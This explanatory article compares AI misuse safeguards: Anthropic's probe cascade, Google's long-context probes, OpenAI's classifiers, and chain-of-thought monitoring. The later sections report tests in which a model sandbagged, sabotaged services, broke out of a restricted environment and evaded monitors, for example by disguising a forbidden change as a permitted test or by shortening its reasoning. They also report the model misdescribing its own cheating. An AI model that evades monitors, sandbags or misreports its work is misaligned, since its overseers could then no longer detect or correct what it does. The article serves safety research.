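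$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In December 2025 Anthropic tested the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, which recorded the system's decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, so it would have cleared about 99% of the escalated cases.

The probe costs almost nothing, and the second stage, trained from Haiku 4.5 in both cascades, costs 3 units. The cost formula therefore gives about $0.055 \times 3 = 0.165$ units for the new system, compared with 1.3 for the earlier cascade. This predicted reduction by a factor of 7.9 is close to the factor of about 8 that Anthropic reports.

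Cunningham and colleagues compare the two cascades with the two earlier designs:

| System | Model under guard | Relative cost of the classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
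| Probe with classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The compute figures are again relative to the separate classifiers in the top row, not to the compute needed to run Claude. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4. The first-generation system added 23.7%, but it guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A Haiku-sized classifier uses the same amount of compute whatever model it guards, so the percentage it adds is smaller for a large model than for a small one. Sonnet 4.5 takes less compute to serve than Opus 4, so the overhead on it is probably above 1%.

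Anthropic's advertised 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is measured against the lighter 2025 system, which covered only chemical weapons. A later version of that design, shown in the top row of the table, refused 0.073%. The new system refuses about a third less than that version, but slightly more than the two systems in between. Most of the improvement in refusals therefore came before the probe, which mainly made the system cheaper to run.

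Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the new system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. This is the lowest rate in the table, but one discovery is too few to show that the new system is more robust than the earlier cascade, where red-teamers found five in 569,000 queries. If the two systems were equally robust, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about half the time. The result is better evidence that Anthropic's eightfold cost reduction did not make the system much easier to break.

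Anthropic also reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets the model to answer all eight test questions. The high-risk vulnerability got it to answer at least six, which would qualify under the looser definition in the paper's introduction, where a majority is enough.

No participant in the earlier cascade's bug bounty found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty can therefore miss such attacks because its participants lack the skill or resources to find them. The production system's results may have the same limitation, because its 1,736 hours of testing came from the same kind of programme.

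The researchers also warn of software bugs, like the one the 2025 contest exposed. A cascade has more connections that can fail than a single classifier does, so a provider has to test the whole route from the probe to the block.

### Google DeepMind's probes and very long inputs

Anthropic tested the probe on inputs of up to 20,000 tokens. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several software projects, and an attacker can put a short harmful request anywhere in that text. Kramár and colleagues found that ordinary probes failed in such cases.

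Probes trained on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash were tested on much longer ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averages its scores over the whole input missed 99% of the attacks, because a few harmful tokens barely change the average. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 and 900,000 harmless ones score −2, the average is still almost exactly −2.

An attention probe is meant to avoid this dilution by learning which tokens deserve more weight, but it still missed 88% of long attacks. Using only the highest-scoring tokens prevents dilution but can cause false alarms, because a very long harmless input has many chances to contain a few high scores by accident. One probe of this type caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long inputs.

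The researchers chose a design between the two. It computes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a short harmful passage can stand out but a single odd token usually can't. Anthropic's 16-token window serves much the same purpose.

The table below compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to act as a classifier. All the figures are error rates.

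| | Average of all tokens | Attention probe | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful gradually | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
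| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe handles long inputs well, but it misses a quarter of the gradual attacks and more than 40% of the rewritten ones. Its overall error in the paper is only 2.6% because the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so that figure is a poor guide to how many attacks get through.

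Another option is to train directly on long inputs. This reduced an attention probe's overall error to 2.4%, but training cost 22 times as much because the stored activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs automatically, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The best had an error of 2.5% after training only on short inputs.

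These results bear on Anthropic's argument for probes, which is that an attacker can fool a model's final output but will find it much harder to manipulate its internal activations. The Gemini probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than the prompted model, but it missed about twice as many of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Anthropic's probe may be harder to fool, since it uses every layer and keeps running while the model answers, whereas the Gemini probes use one layer and only the input. Kramár and colleagues didn't test an all-layer probe, so their results don't show whether it is.

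They also built a cascade, which differs from Anthropic's in having two thresholds. The probe alone clears requests with very low scores and flags those with very high ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest. Because attacks are rare, skipping the second check on requests with very high scores saves very little compute. It can still improve accuracy if the probe is more reliable than the larger model on those requests, but then nothing corrects the probe when an extreme score is wrong.

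When the cascade sent about 8% of cases to Flash, its overall error was lower than that of either classifier alone. The reported cost was roughly 2% of the cost of running Flash on everything. If all requests cost the same, escalating 8% of them would cost at least 8% as much, so either the escalated requests were shorter than average or the two figures refer to different thresholds. Length matters in any cascade because the $e$ in the cost formula is the share of the second stage's work that still has to be done. If the first stage escalated only the longest conversations, the provider's bill could be high even with a low escalation rate.

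The margins of error are wide enough that the gain in accuracy could be due to chance, but the saving is far too large to be. As the second stage, the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Flash at every level of spending. Google has since put probes for cyber misuse into production in Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment.

### OpenAI's topic filter and safety reasoner

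The first tier of OpenAI's cascade checks only whether a conversation concerns either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic's probe looks for harmful exchanges, including jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the cascade's parts work together for the three models in that family: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

All three models have a fast topic classifier of the kind OpenAI used for earlier releases. Sol and Terra also have topic classifiers that read the model's activations. Content flagged by any of these classifiers goes to the second tier, a safety reasoner similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which blocks answers in the high-risk categories.

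OpenAI also introduced activation classifiers for higher-risk uses of Sol and Terra, and later used them on Astra. These classifiers can pause an answer while a separate check examines it. OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. Concerning conversations also go to the safety reasoner.

Escalating whenever any classifier fires makes it harder for an attack to get past the first tier, but it also increases the number of escalations. The topic filter adds more, because it escalates a student's question about cell membranes as well as a request for help with a toxin. The cost therefore depends heavily on what customers ask about. If 5% of one company's traffic concerns the two subjects and 50% of another's does, the second company's traffic costs ten times as much to check with the reasoner. The first tier's task is easier, though,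 because recognising a subject takes less understanding than recognising harmful intent. The filter can still fail if an attacker disguises the subject.

OpenAI measured the recall of the whole system on a set of deliberately difficult cases. Some came from real traffic and from its investigations team, and others were synthetic. Experts in the two fields checked the cases.

| | Prompt | Answer | Overall |
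|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are higher than the others, presumably because the system can catch a case at either point. If all three columns cover the same cases, the two checks overlap heavily in cybersecurity. Checking the prompt misses 25.1% of cases, checking the answer misses 20.2%, and 19.4% escape both, compared with about 5% if the misses were independent. Checking the prompt therefore adds less than one percentage point to what checking the answer catches. In biology it adds about five points.

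OpenAI's checks on cyber prompts and answers seem to fail mostly on the same cases, so running both adds cost without adding much recall. Anthropic, by contrast, gained a great deal from an inexpensive second check when it combined a probe with a classifier, because the two tended to miss different attacks.

The test set was deliberately difficult, so these figures don't mean that a fifth of real cyberattack requests get through. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for them, which makes them hard to compare with Anthropic's or Google's results. In a separate early biology test, red-teamers attempted six tasks based on novel threats, and the safeguards flagged 93.5% of their key prompts.

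## What does reading the model's reasoning add?

OpenAI's checks on cyber prompts and answers miss mostly the same cases, so another check is worth adding only if it uses different evidence. The chain of thought, which a model writes while working on a task, may provide some. It often includes the task's apparent purpose, whose computers are involved and the model's planned next steps. Some of this may appear in neither the request nor the answer.

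### How a chain-of-thought monitor works

A chain-of-thought monitor is a classifier or language model that receives a transcript of the served model's work. OpenAI compares three kinds of monitor in its tests:

- A chain-of-thought-only monitor receives the inputs and the reasoning.
- An action-only monitor receives the inputs, the tool calls with their results, and the final output.
- A full-context monitor receives the inputs, the reasoning, and the tool calls with their results. OpenAI uses this kind for Astra in production.

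The monitor also needs to be told what to look for. In one set of tests, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking read other models' reasoning for signs that they were behaving well only because they suspected a test. For the test with decoy targets, the instructions identified the decoy server and said that a general awareness of being tested did not count. Without that detail, the monitor might have flagged every passing mention of a grader.

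The monitor's verdict can be yes or no, or it can be graded. To estimate how Astra would behave in its employees' coding work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks with simulated tool results. Its monitor gave each new turn a category of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, or one in about 1,600 tasks, and none at level 4. Another 13.6% of tasks received level 1 or 2, so a monitor that stopped work at every flag would interrupt about one task in seven.

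The reasoning comes before the answer or tool call it leads to, so a provider could hold each step until the monitor clears it. That would delay every step of a long task. OpenAI avoids this delay by running its monitor alongside Astra. Users of ChatGPT and Codex may be able to review a task that the monitor has halted, but OpenAI says that the task will stop on other routes, such as the API.

A chain-of-thought monitor differs from a safety reasoner, like the one in the second tier of OpenAI's cascade, because its input includes the reasoning the served model wrote while doing the work. A safety reasoner writes out its own reasoning, and the monitor may do so too (OpenAI's tests used GPT-5.6 Sol at a high reasoning setting). A provider could add the served model's reasoning to a safety reasoner's input and get both checks from one model.

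Outsiders who want to monitor a model's reasoning depend on what the provider releases. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, intends to monitor summaries of models' reasoning during its cyber tests. When it tested Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

### A harmless-looking request

Suppose a user gives a coding agent access to a folder and asks for a script that lists which office computers haven't installed last month's security update. Administrators write such scripts all the time, and a request classifier doesn't flag the request.

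The agent opens the folder to find the list of computers, which belong to a dental clinic. Among several hundred other files is a draft ransom note addressed to that clinic. The agent's refusal training should stop it here, but the user has included a working jailbreak. In its reasoning, the agent concludes that the machines belong to the clinic in the note and that the user probably wants to know which are easiest to break into, then decides to write an ordinary inventory script. It produces a tidy script with comments about maintenance.

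An exchange classifier reads only the request and the script, which both look innocent. An action-only monitor also reads the ransom note, along with everything else the agent opened, but it has to pick out the note and connect it with the list of computers. The chain-of-thought monitor can read that connection in the agent's reasoning before the agent writes the script.

If the provider holds the answer until the monitor has finished, the user gets nothing. If the monitor runs while the model is answering, the script may be complete before the monitor raises a flag, but the provider may still be able to stop the agent from running it on the clinic's network.

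If there is no ransom note and the user claims that the clinic has hired him, the agent may reason that it is helping a contractor check his client's computers, as it would for a real contractor. The monitor then finds no stated harmful purpose, because the agent never inferred one.

### What reading the reasoning gained in tests

The approach goes back to *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a March 2025 paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI on misbehaviour by the models themselves. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, followed it with a set of tests for monitorability, which OpenAI has since run on Astra.

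OpenAI defines chain-of-thought monitorability as whether a monitor can infer particular properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. In each test, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers compare the monitor's answer with the correct one, which comes from a grader. There are three types of test:

- **Intervention:** the researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the model's answer.
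- **Process:** the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome:** the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether a model cheated on a programming task.

The score, called g-mean², is the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which is simply their product:

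$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is recall, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is one minus the false-positive rate. A monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate scores $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. One that flags everything has perfect recall but scores 0, and one that flags by coin toss scores 0.25.

Monitors that could read the reasoning, with or without the actions, did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and outputs. Monitors' scores also generally rose as the models wrote longer chains of thought. OpenAI reports the same pattern in the original study and in its tests of Astra, although Astra's reasoning is less informative than its predecessor's.

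Reading the model's reasoning helps most when the same action could be innocent or harmful. If a model deliberately does poor work, its actions can look exactly like an honest failure. OpenAI expects a monitor that sees only actions to catch many highly destructive ones, because those actions are incriminating enough on their own. In misuse, such a monitor would probably catch an agent running a working exploit against a hospital's live server, but the clinic's inventory script could be innocent or harmful.

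The reasoning can also mislead a monitor that has too little other context. Some of OpenAI's tests check whether an agent got the user's consent before a risky step. The chain-of-thought-only monitor was sometimes wrong in these tests because it couldn't see a later message in which the user had given approval. A full-context monitor avoids this kind of mistake but costs more to run.

OpenAI designed these tests and ran them on its own models. It included some results based on as few as three positive cases, so the average is more reliable than the score for any one task. The tests also gave the models no particular reason to avoid detection.

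Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a simpler measure in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They divide monitorability into legibility (whether a human can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning contains everything a human would need to reach the same output). In the clinic example, a plan in private shorthand would lack legibility, while a plan that discussed only the script's layout would be legible but might lack coverage.

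Emmons and colleagues wrote a prompt that lets any capable language model score both properties, and they checked it on artificially degraded reasoning. Several leading models scored well on difficult benchmarks. But models most need to reason in writing when a problem is difficult, so they may write much less reasoning for a harmful request that they can answer with little thought. Emmons and colleagues also warn that their method measures only default behaviour and can't replace stress tests of models that try to evade a monitor.

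### Does evidence about misbehaving models apply to malicious users?

Most published evidence for chain-of-thought monitoring concerns misbehavior by models rather than misuse by users. OpenAI's tests cover whether a model cheated, followed a hint or acted without consent, but not whether the user was planning a crime.

Monitoring a model's reasoning may be easier when the user is malicious than when the model is misaligned. A misaligned model may need to hide its aim from the user and the provider, but a model carrying out an attacker's request may state the attacker's aim openly as it plans the work.

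Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder and chief executive, discusses the company's safeguard tests in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He says his team can usually jailbreak a model, but that it's "really hard to get it to shut up about the evil thing". If he could have only one safeguard, he would monitor transcripts and force the model to reason before it answers. If he could have two, he would also train the model to reason about whether to refuse, which he says improves its decisions and makes its reasoning easier to monitor. His view carries some weight because he is an experienced red-teamer, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

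One of OpenAI's misalignment tests comes close to measuring misuse. Astra rarely attacked the decoy targets on its own, so OpenAI told it to, which makes the test a reasonable stand-in for an attacker using the model. When the instructions did not mention monitoring, a monitor that could read the reasoning but not the tool calls caught every successful attack. It caught fewer when the instructions mentioned monitoring, which a real attacker could easily do. A real attacker would also be less likely to ask openly, because the request classifier might block an open request before the model reasoned about it.

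Even if the reasoning is just as revealing in misuse, the monitor has to judge it by a different standard. OpenAI's severity level 3, for instance, depends on whether a reasonable user would object, so a monitor that applied it literally could let through an attacker's explicit plan for a break-in. To detect misuse, the monitor needs a policy on what ordinary users are not allowed to have, such as the rules behind Anthropic's classifiers.

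Changing the policy is probably easier than building a new monitor, since Martin and Roger's results suggest that recognising cyberattack requests and recognising misbehaving agents take much the same skill. But they trained on misuse and tested on misalignment, so a provider would need to test whether training on misalignment also helps detect misuse.

Users can also deceive the served model, which is a harder problem. An agent that exceeds its instructions can compare them with its own plan, but an agent that a user has lied to may have no sign that anything is wrong. Gleave says that many of the most effective jailbreaks resemble social engineering, such as a claim to be a licensed expert. If the model accepts the claim, its reasoning will describe legitimate work, as in the second version of the clinic example. The model's refusals and the chain-of-thought monitor then fail together,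 since both depend on the model's judgement of the user. Gleave similarly objects that activation probes make a provider's defences more likely to fail together because they rely on the same activations.

A monitor can apply a stricter standard to a user's claims than the model whose reasoning it reads. If it also receives the user's messages, it can flag a doubtful claim that the served model treated as true. If it receives the tool calls, it can check whether the agent's targets match the user's account. But a monitor with these inputs does much the same job as an exchange classifier or a safety reasoner, so the model's reasoning adds less.

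The user can also try to shape the reasoning directly, for example by asking the model to keep it brief. Timm and colleagues think the provider may have an advantage here. A provider has to train a model's answers to follow users' instructions on style and format, or the product would be annoying to use, but it doesn't have to train the hidden reasoning to do so. If an attacker gets the model to encode or translate its answer, the reasoning may therefore stay in plain language, where a monitor can read it. This argument is weaker for a model that can control its own reasoning well, and Astra can do this better than its predecessors.

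### Can models recognise the harm in a request?

A served model can only write about a harmful purpose that it recognises. Timm and colleagues tested recognition on 360 harmful requests. Half made the intent plain, and the rest asked for dangerous technical details without stating a purpose. The researchers used no jailbreaks and asked each model to label every request as harmful or safe and briefly explain why. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled all 360 as harmful, and xAI's Grok 4.5 labelled all but one as harmful.

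The researchers ran this test to check their set of requests, and its near-perfect scores are much weaker evidence about monitors than they appear. A request counted as labelled "harmful" if the model refused to label it or an API blocked the attempt. When the researchers asked Fable to answer the same requests, Anthropic's API blocked every one before Fable generated any text. If the API also blocked the labelling prompts, which contained the same requests, Fable's perfect score reflects Anthropic's classifiers and is little evidence of how well Fable itself recognizes harmful requests.

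Gemini's score is more informative, because Google's API blocked none of the 216 requests about radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks when the researchers sent them to be answered. But the test included no harmless requests, so a model that labeled every request harmful would have scored just as well.

The researchers also asked about harm directly, whereas a chain-of-thought monitor depends on the served model to mention it unprompted. In this respect, their test is closer to the self-assessment that Zhang and colleagues built for Claude, which asks the model about harm after it has answered. A direct test of chain-of-thought monitoring would jailbreak the models on the same requests and count how often their reasoning mentioned the harm.

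Timm and colleagues' other results show that a model can recognise a request as harmful and still help with it. They sent each request to the models ten times without a jailbreak. Grok gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 360 requests, including 7 of the 36 technical requests about radiological and nuclear weapons. All but one request in the whole set had received a "harmful" label, so at least 14 of those 15 had. The automated grader sometimes mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one, so the true numbers may be lower.

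A chain-of-thought monitor could help most in these cases, because refusal training failed but Grok's reasoning may still have mentioned the danger before it answered. If so, a monitor could have stopped the answer. Timm and colleagues scored only the final text, so it isn't clear how often the reasoning mentioned the danger.

### Which providers monitor reasoning?

OpenAI has described the broadest monitoring. It first monitored its employees' Codex traffic and many of its training runs. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company now uses significant compute to monitor all tool-using work in Astra's external deployment for misalignment. It also monitors all of its internal tool-using work with Astra.

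The restriction to tool use matters more for some kinds of misuse than for others. A cyberattack by an AI agent involves many tool calls, so the monitoring covers it. A question about a nerve agent that Astra can answer from memory may involve none. For those questions, OpenAI relies on Astra's refusals, the topic classifiers and the safety reasoner.

Even for cyberattacks, OpenAI lists the monitor under alignment, separately from its safeguards against abuse. The monitor might still stop an attacker whose agent does something that looks unauthorised, but OpenAI's figures for it don't show how often that would happen.

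Less is clear about the other three companies in FAR.AI's tests. Anthropic's papers on its classifiers and on self-assessment describe other ways to use Claude's understanding of a request, but don't say whether a separate monitor checks Claude's reasoning for misuse. Google's probes for cyber misuse read Gemini's activations, and the measure Emmons and colleagues propose is a research tool for developers, so neither is evidence that Google screens Gemini's reasoning. Gleave includes chain-of-thought monitors among the layers developers use, but the notes to The Cognitive Revolution episode don't name a company that uses them.

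FAR.AI's tests can't show what reading the model's reasoning adds at Anthropic, Google or xAI. The researchers sent requests through each company's API and scored the text it returned, and a refusal looks much the same whether it came from the model or from a monitor that had read the model's reasoning.

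## When does the model's reasoning mislead a monitor?

A chain-of-thought monitor is only as reliable as the reasoning it reads. The main reason to trust that reasoning is that a model can do only a limited amount of work without writing anything down. To produce one token, it processes its input through a fixed number of layers, probably around a hundred in today's largest models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that if a question needs more processing than that, the model has to write an intermediate result in its chain of thought and run again with that result in its input. A monitor can read these intermediate results too.

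Some studies have found that a hint can change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) summarises the reply that the models in those studies could answer without reasoning, so what they wrote may have been a justification for an answer they had already computed. In a 2025 paper, Emmons and colleagues argued that reasoning becomes monitorable when a model needs it to reach the answer, and monitoring worked almost perfectly in their tests of such tasks.

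Chain-of-thought monitoring offers protection only as long as models need to write out their reasoning. A position paper led by the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni warned as early as mid-2025 that this could change, and called such monitoring a fragile opportunity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

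### Reasoning that omits what drove the answer

In October 2026 Bürger and colleagues showed that a monitor can fail even when the model needs its chain of thought. They gave four open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families three tasks that are hard without reasoning. The models had to diagnose one of 10 thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient, choose among 48 diseases after reading a patient interview, and work out which of 14 Olympic sports an athlete competed in.

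The researchers removed one fact at a time from the prompt and measured how often the model still got the answer right. If $p_1$ is the rate of correct answers with the fact and $p_0$ the rate without it, then

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

is the smallest share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly in 50% of runs when it knows the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't. Then $R$ is 20%, so sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. A second model read the reasoning behind the correct answers and recorded the share, $a$, in which the first model actually used the fact and did not merely repeat it. The monitorability score is $a/R$, capped at 1. If only 2% of the chains of thought used the patient's sex, the score would be 0.1.

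To rule out after-the-fact justification, Bürger and colleagues also calculated the score using only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without reasoning. On the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers in these cases, and an item labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence, so both scores were close to zero. Sex and age also had low scores on the task with 48 diseases.

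A model might use its reasoning for one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values, and consider the patient's sex only when it answers. To test this, the researchers took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, added the sex to the prompt, and had the model answer with that reasoning fixed. The added fact had only about 7% of its usual effect, and the thyroxine item had about 14%. Most of the influence therefore seems to come through the reasoning. Knowing the patient's sex changes what the model writes, but the model doesn't write that sex is the reason.

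This is good evidence against the simple version of the necessity argument, but it comes from harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters. The method also can't identify which individual answers a fact influenced. Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work when a model has to devote many consecutive steps to what the monitor is looking for, provided the model can't control its reasoning well and training hasn't put pressure on that reasoning.

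Planning how to break into a company's network probably takes many such steps, but believing a user who claims to be a security engineer may not. The claim could make the model more willing to help, just as a patient's sex makes one diagnosis more likely, and it might never appear in the reasoning.

OpenAI found similar omissions in Astra. When a health question included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning justified them on what looked like independent grounds. In coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, Astra often described its workaround as an ordinary way to organise code, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more open about bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but a monitor looking for an admission would still miss more cheating by Astra than by GPT-5.6 Sol.

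### Short reasoning on easy tasks

The necessity argument weakens as models improve, because some tasks that once required written reasoning no longer do. The UK's AI Security Institute tested this with problems from mathematics competitions. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the problems at a difficulty of 30.9 minutes, while Sol could solve about half at 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. But Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites a separate test with a similar result, in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1.

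Astra is less monitorable than Sol mostly because its chains of thought are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap between the models largely closed in several tests. It remained in the health test with patients' opinions and in a test of destructive actions. The UK institute found that people can generally follow Astra's reasoning, but that it is more compressed than Sol's and contains more phrases with no clear meaning.

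OpenAI says it has no plans to offer a setting that turns off Astra's reasoning, so an attacker can't turn it off that way. But Astra can still answer with very little reasoning when a task doesn't need much.

### Training that rewards clean-looking reasoning

Laboratories train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader also reads the chain of thought and takes off points when the model writes about cheating, the model can raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. The grader can't tell these apart unless it catches the cheating some other way, so it may train the model to hide the reasoning a monitor needs to read. Baker and colleagues warned of this obfuscation in their 2025 paper.

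As a precaution, developers usually hide the chain of thought from the grader, which scores only the model's answer and actions. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning, but its verdict doesn't affect the reward. When this monitor finds a model planning to cheat, the developer has to repair the task or improve the grader, which is slower than penalising the reasoning. The precaution also complicates Gleave's proposal to train models to reason about whether to refuse. If a grader rewarded careful-sounding reasoning, the model might learn to produce such reasoning regardless of what it was about to do.

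OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of the chain of thought. Even so, Astra became better at controlling its reasoning as reinforcement learning went on, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI is still investigating why. One possible cause is indirect pressure. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes the answers more discreet may also make the reasoning more discreet, even if graders never see the reasoning.

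### Designs that move computation out of text

A developer can also let a model compute for longer before it writes each token by repeating some of its layers, a design called recurrent depth. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs layers 2 and 3 three times before going on to layer 4, so the data pass through eight layers instead of four. The extra steps produce no text for a monitor to read. In an extreme version, a model would pass its internal numbers back to the first layer until it had finished the task, with no written reasoning at all.

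Shortly before Astra's launch, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used a technique of this kind, which made Astra more capable but hid some of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused" but, according to Infobae, didn't deny that Astra's processing was deeper. In a post quoted by Understanding AI, he also said that the depth of OpenAI's current models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

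The monitorability section of OpenAI's system card names no technique and mentions only "any architectural changes". OpenAI is "quite confident" that such changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. This doesn't rule out that they help Astra do more without writing out its reasoning, which is the main worry about recurrent depth. OpenAI has found that Astra's control over its reasoning and its ability to work without writing it out rose together.

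If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra's design is a modest step. Astral Codex Ten points out that running layers twice is no worse for monitoring than building a model with twice as many layers, and developers have added layers for years without much objection. Developers also have a financial reason to limit looping, since each extra pass uses computing power that could have produced more written reasoning. But that incentive depends on what is currently cheapest and works best, and future models could loop much more.

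### How well can Astra evade a monitor?

OpenAI uses more than 13,000 tasks to measure how well a model controls its reasoning. Each task pairs an ordinary question with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write only in lower case or avoid certain words. On question-answering tasks with chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In its own test, the UK institute got 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, and found that control weakens considerably as the reasoning gets longer.

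These figures measure how well Astra follows instructions about its reasoning, not how often it hides anything in normal use. But some results would worry anyone who relies on a monitor. When OpenAI told Astra not to think about a history question in its chain of thought, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to do things it shouldn't and hide them, then checked whether monitors caught it. The table compares monitors that read only the reasoning with monitors that also read Astra's actions.

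| What OpenAI told Astra to do secretly | Monitor with reasoning only | Monitor with reasoning and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy target | Missed some attacks | Caught every attack |
| Break out of a restricted environment | Missed some attempts, mostly when Astra reasoned little | Caught every successful attempt |
| Sabotage a copy of OpenAI's internal services | Missed far more than with Sol | Missed almost none |
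| Fail questions about dangerous knowledge | Caught under 11% | Caught almost none |
| Fail coding tasks | Caught none | Caught 2.1% |

Astra's actions revealed its misbehaviour in the first three tasks but not in the last two, where a wrong answer could have been an honest mistake. In the last two tasks, the monitor with access to actions was also different. It was the first layer of OpenAI's production system, whereas the monitors in the other tasks were set up to look for a specific kind of misbehaviour. The production monitor did almost as badly on the knowledge questions with Sol, so Astra did not introduce that weakness.

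Production monitoring also had trouble with the sabotage task. OpenAI's system gives each alert a priority and pages the security team only for the highest. Astra sometimes avoided triggering a highest-priority alert. In one case, it also evaded a specialised monitor that could read everything by presenting a forbidden change as a small, permitted test.

Astra sometimes wrote less reasoning even without instructions to hide it. In one version of the decoy test, OpenAI told Astra only that a monitor would read its reasoning. Astra then wrote far less, and some of its successful attacks contained no reasoning. A similar notice did not have this effect on the knowledge questions.

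### OpenAI's reply and the objections to it

OpenAI gives three reasons for releasing Astra despite these results: the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide a code in innocent-looking text, and Astra appears to be better aligned than Sol.

The main evidence on hidden codes is a test in which Astra had to solve a hard maths problem in secret while writing software. OpenAI chose problems that Astra needed 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and a monitor with access to everything caught Astra every time. This supports the necessity argument for long reasoning. But OpenAI had told the monitor to look for irrelevant maths, and a monitor in daily use wouldn't have such precise instructions. The test also doesn't rule out a code for shorter or simpler plans.

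Better alignment would make evasion less likely, but some of the evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol depends on what the models write in their reasoning. In the replay of OpenAI employees' coding tasks, Astra received fewer than half as many serious flags as Sol. OpenAI identified this misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, so if Astra's reasoning reveals less, its count could be lower even if it behaved just as badly. Astra also did much better than Sol in OpenAI's tests of actions, which avoid this problem.

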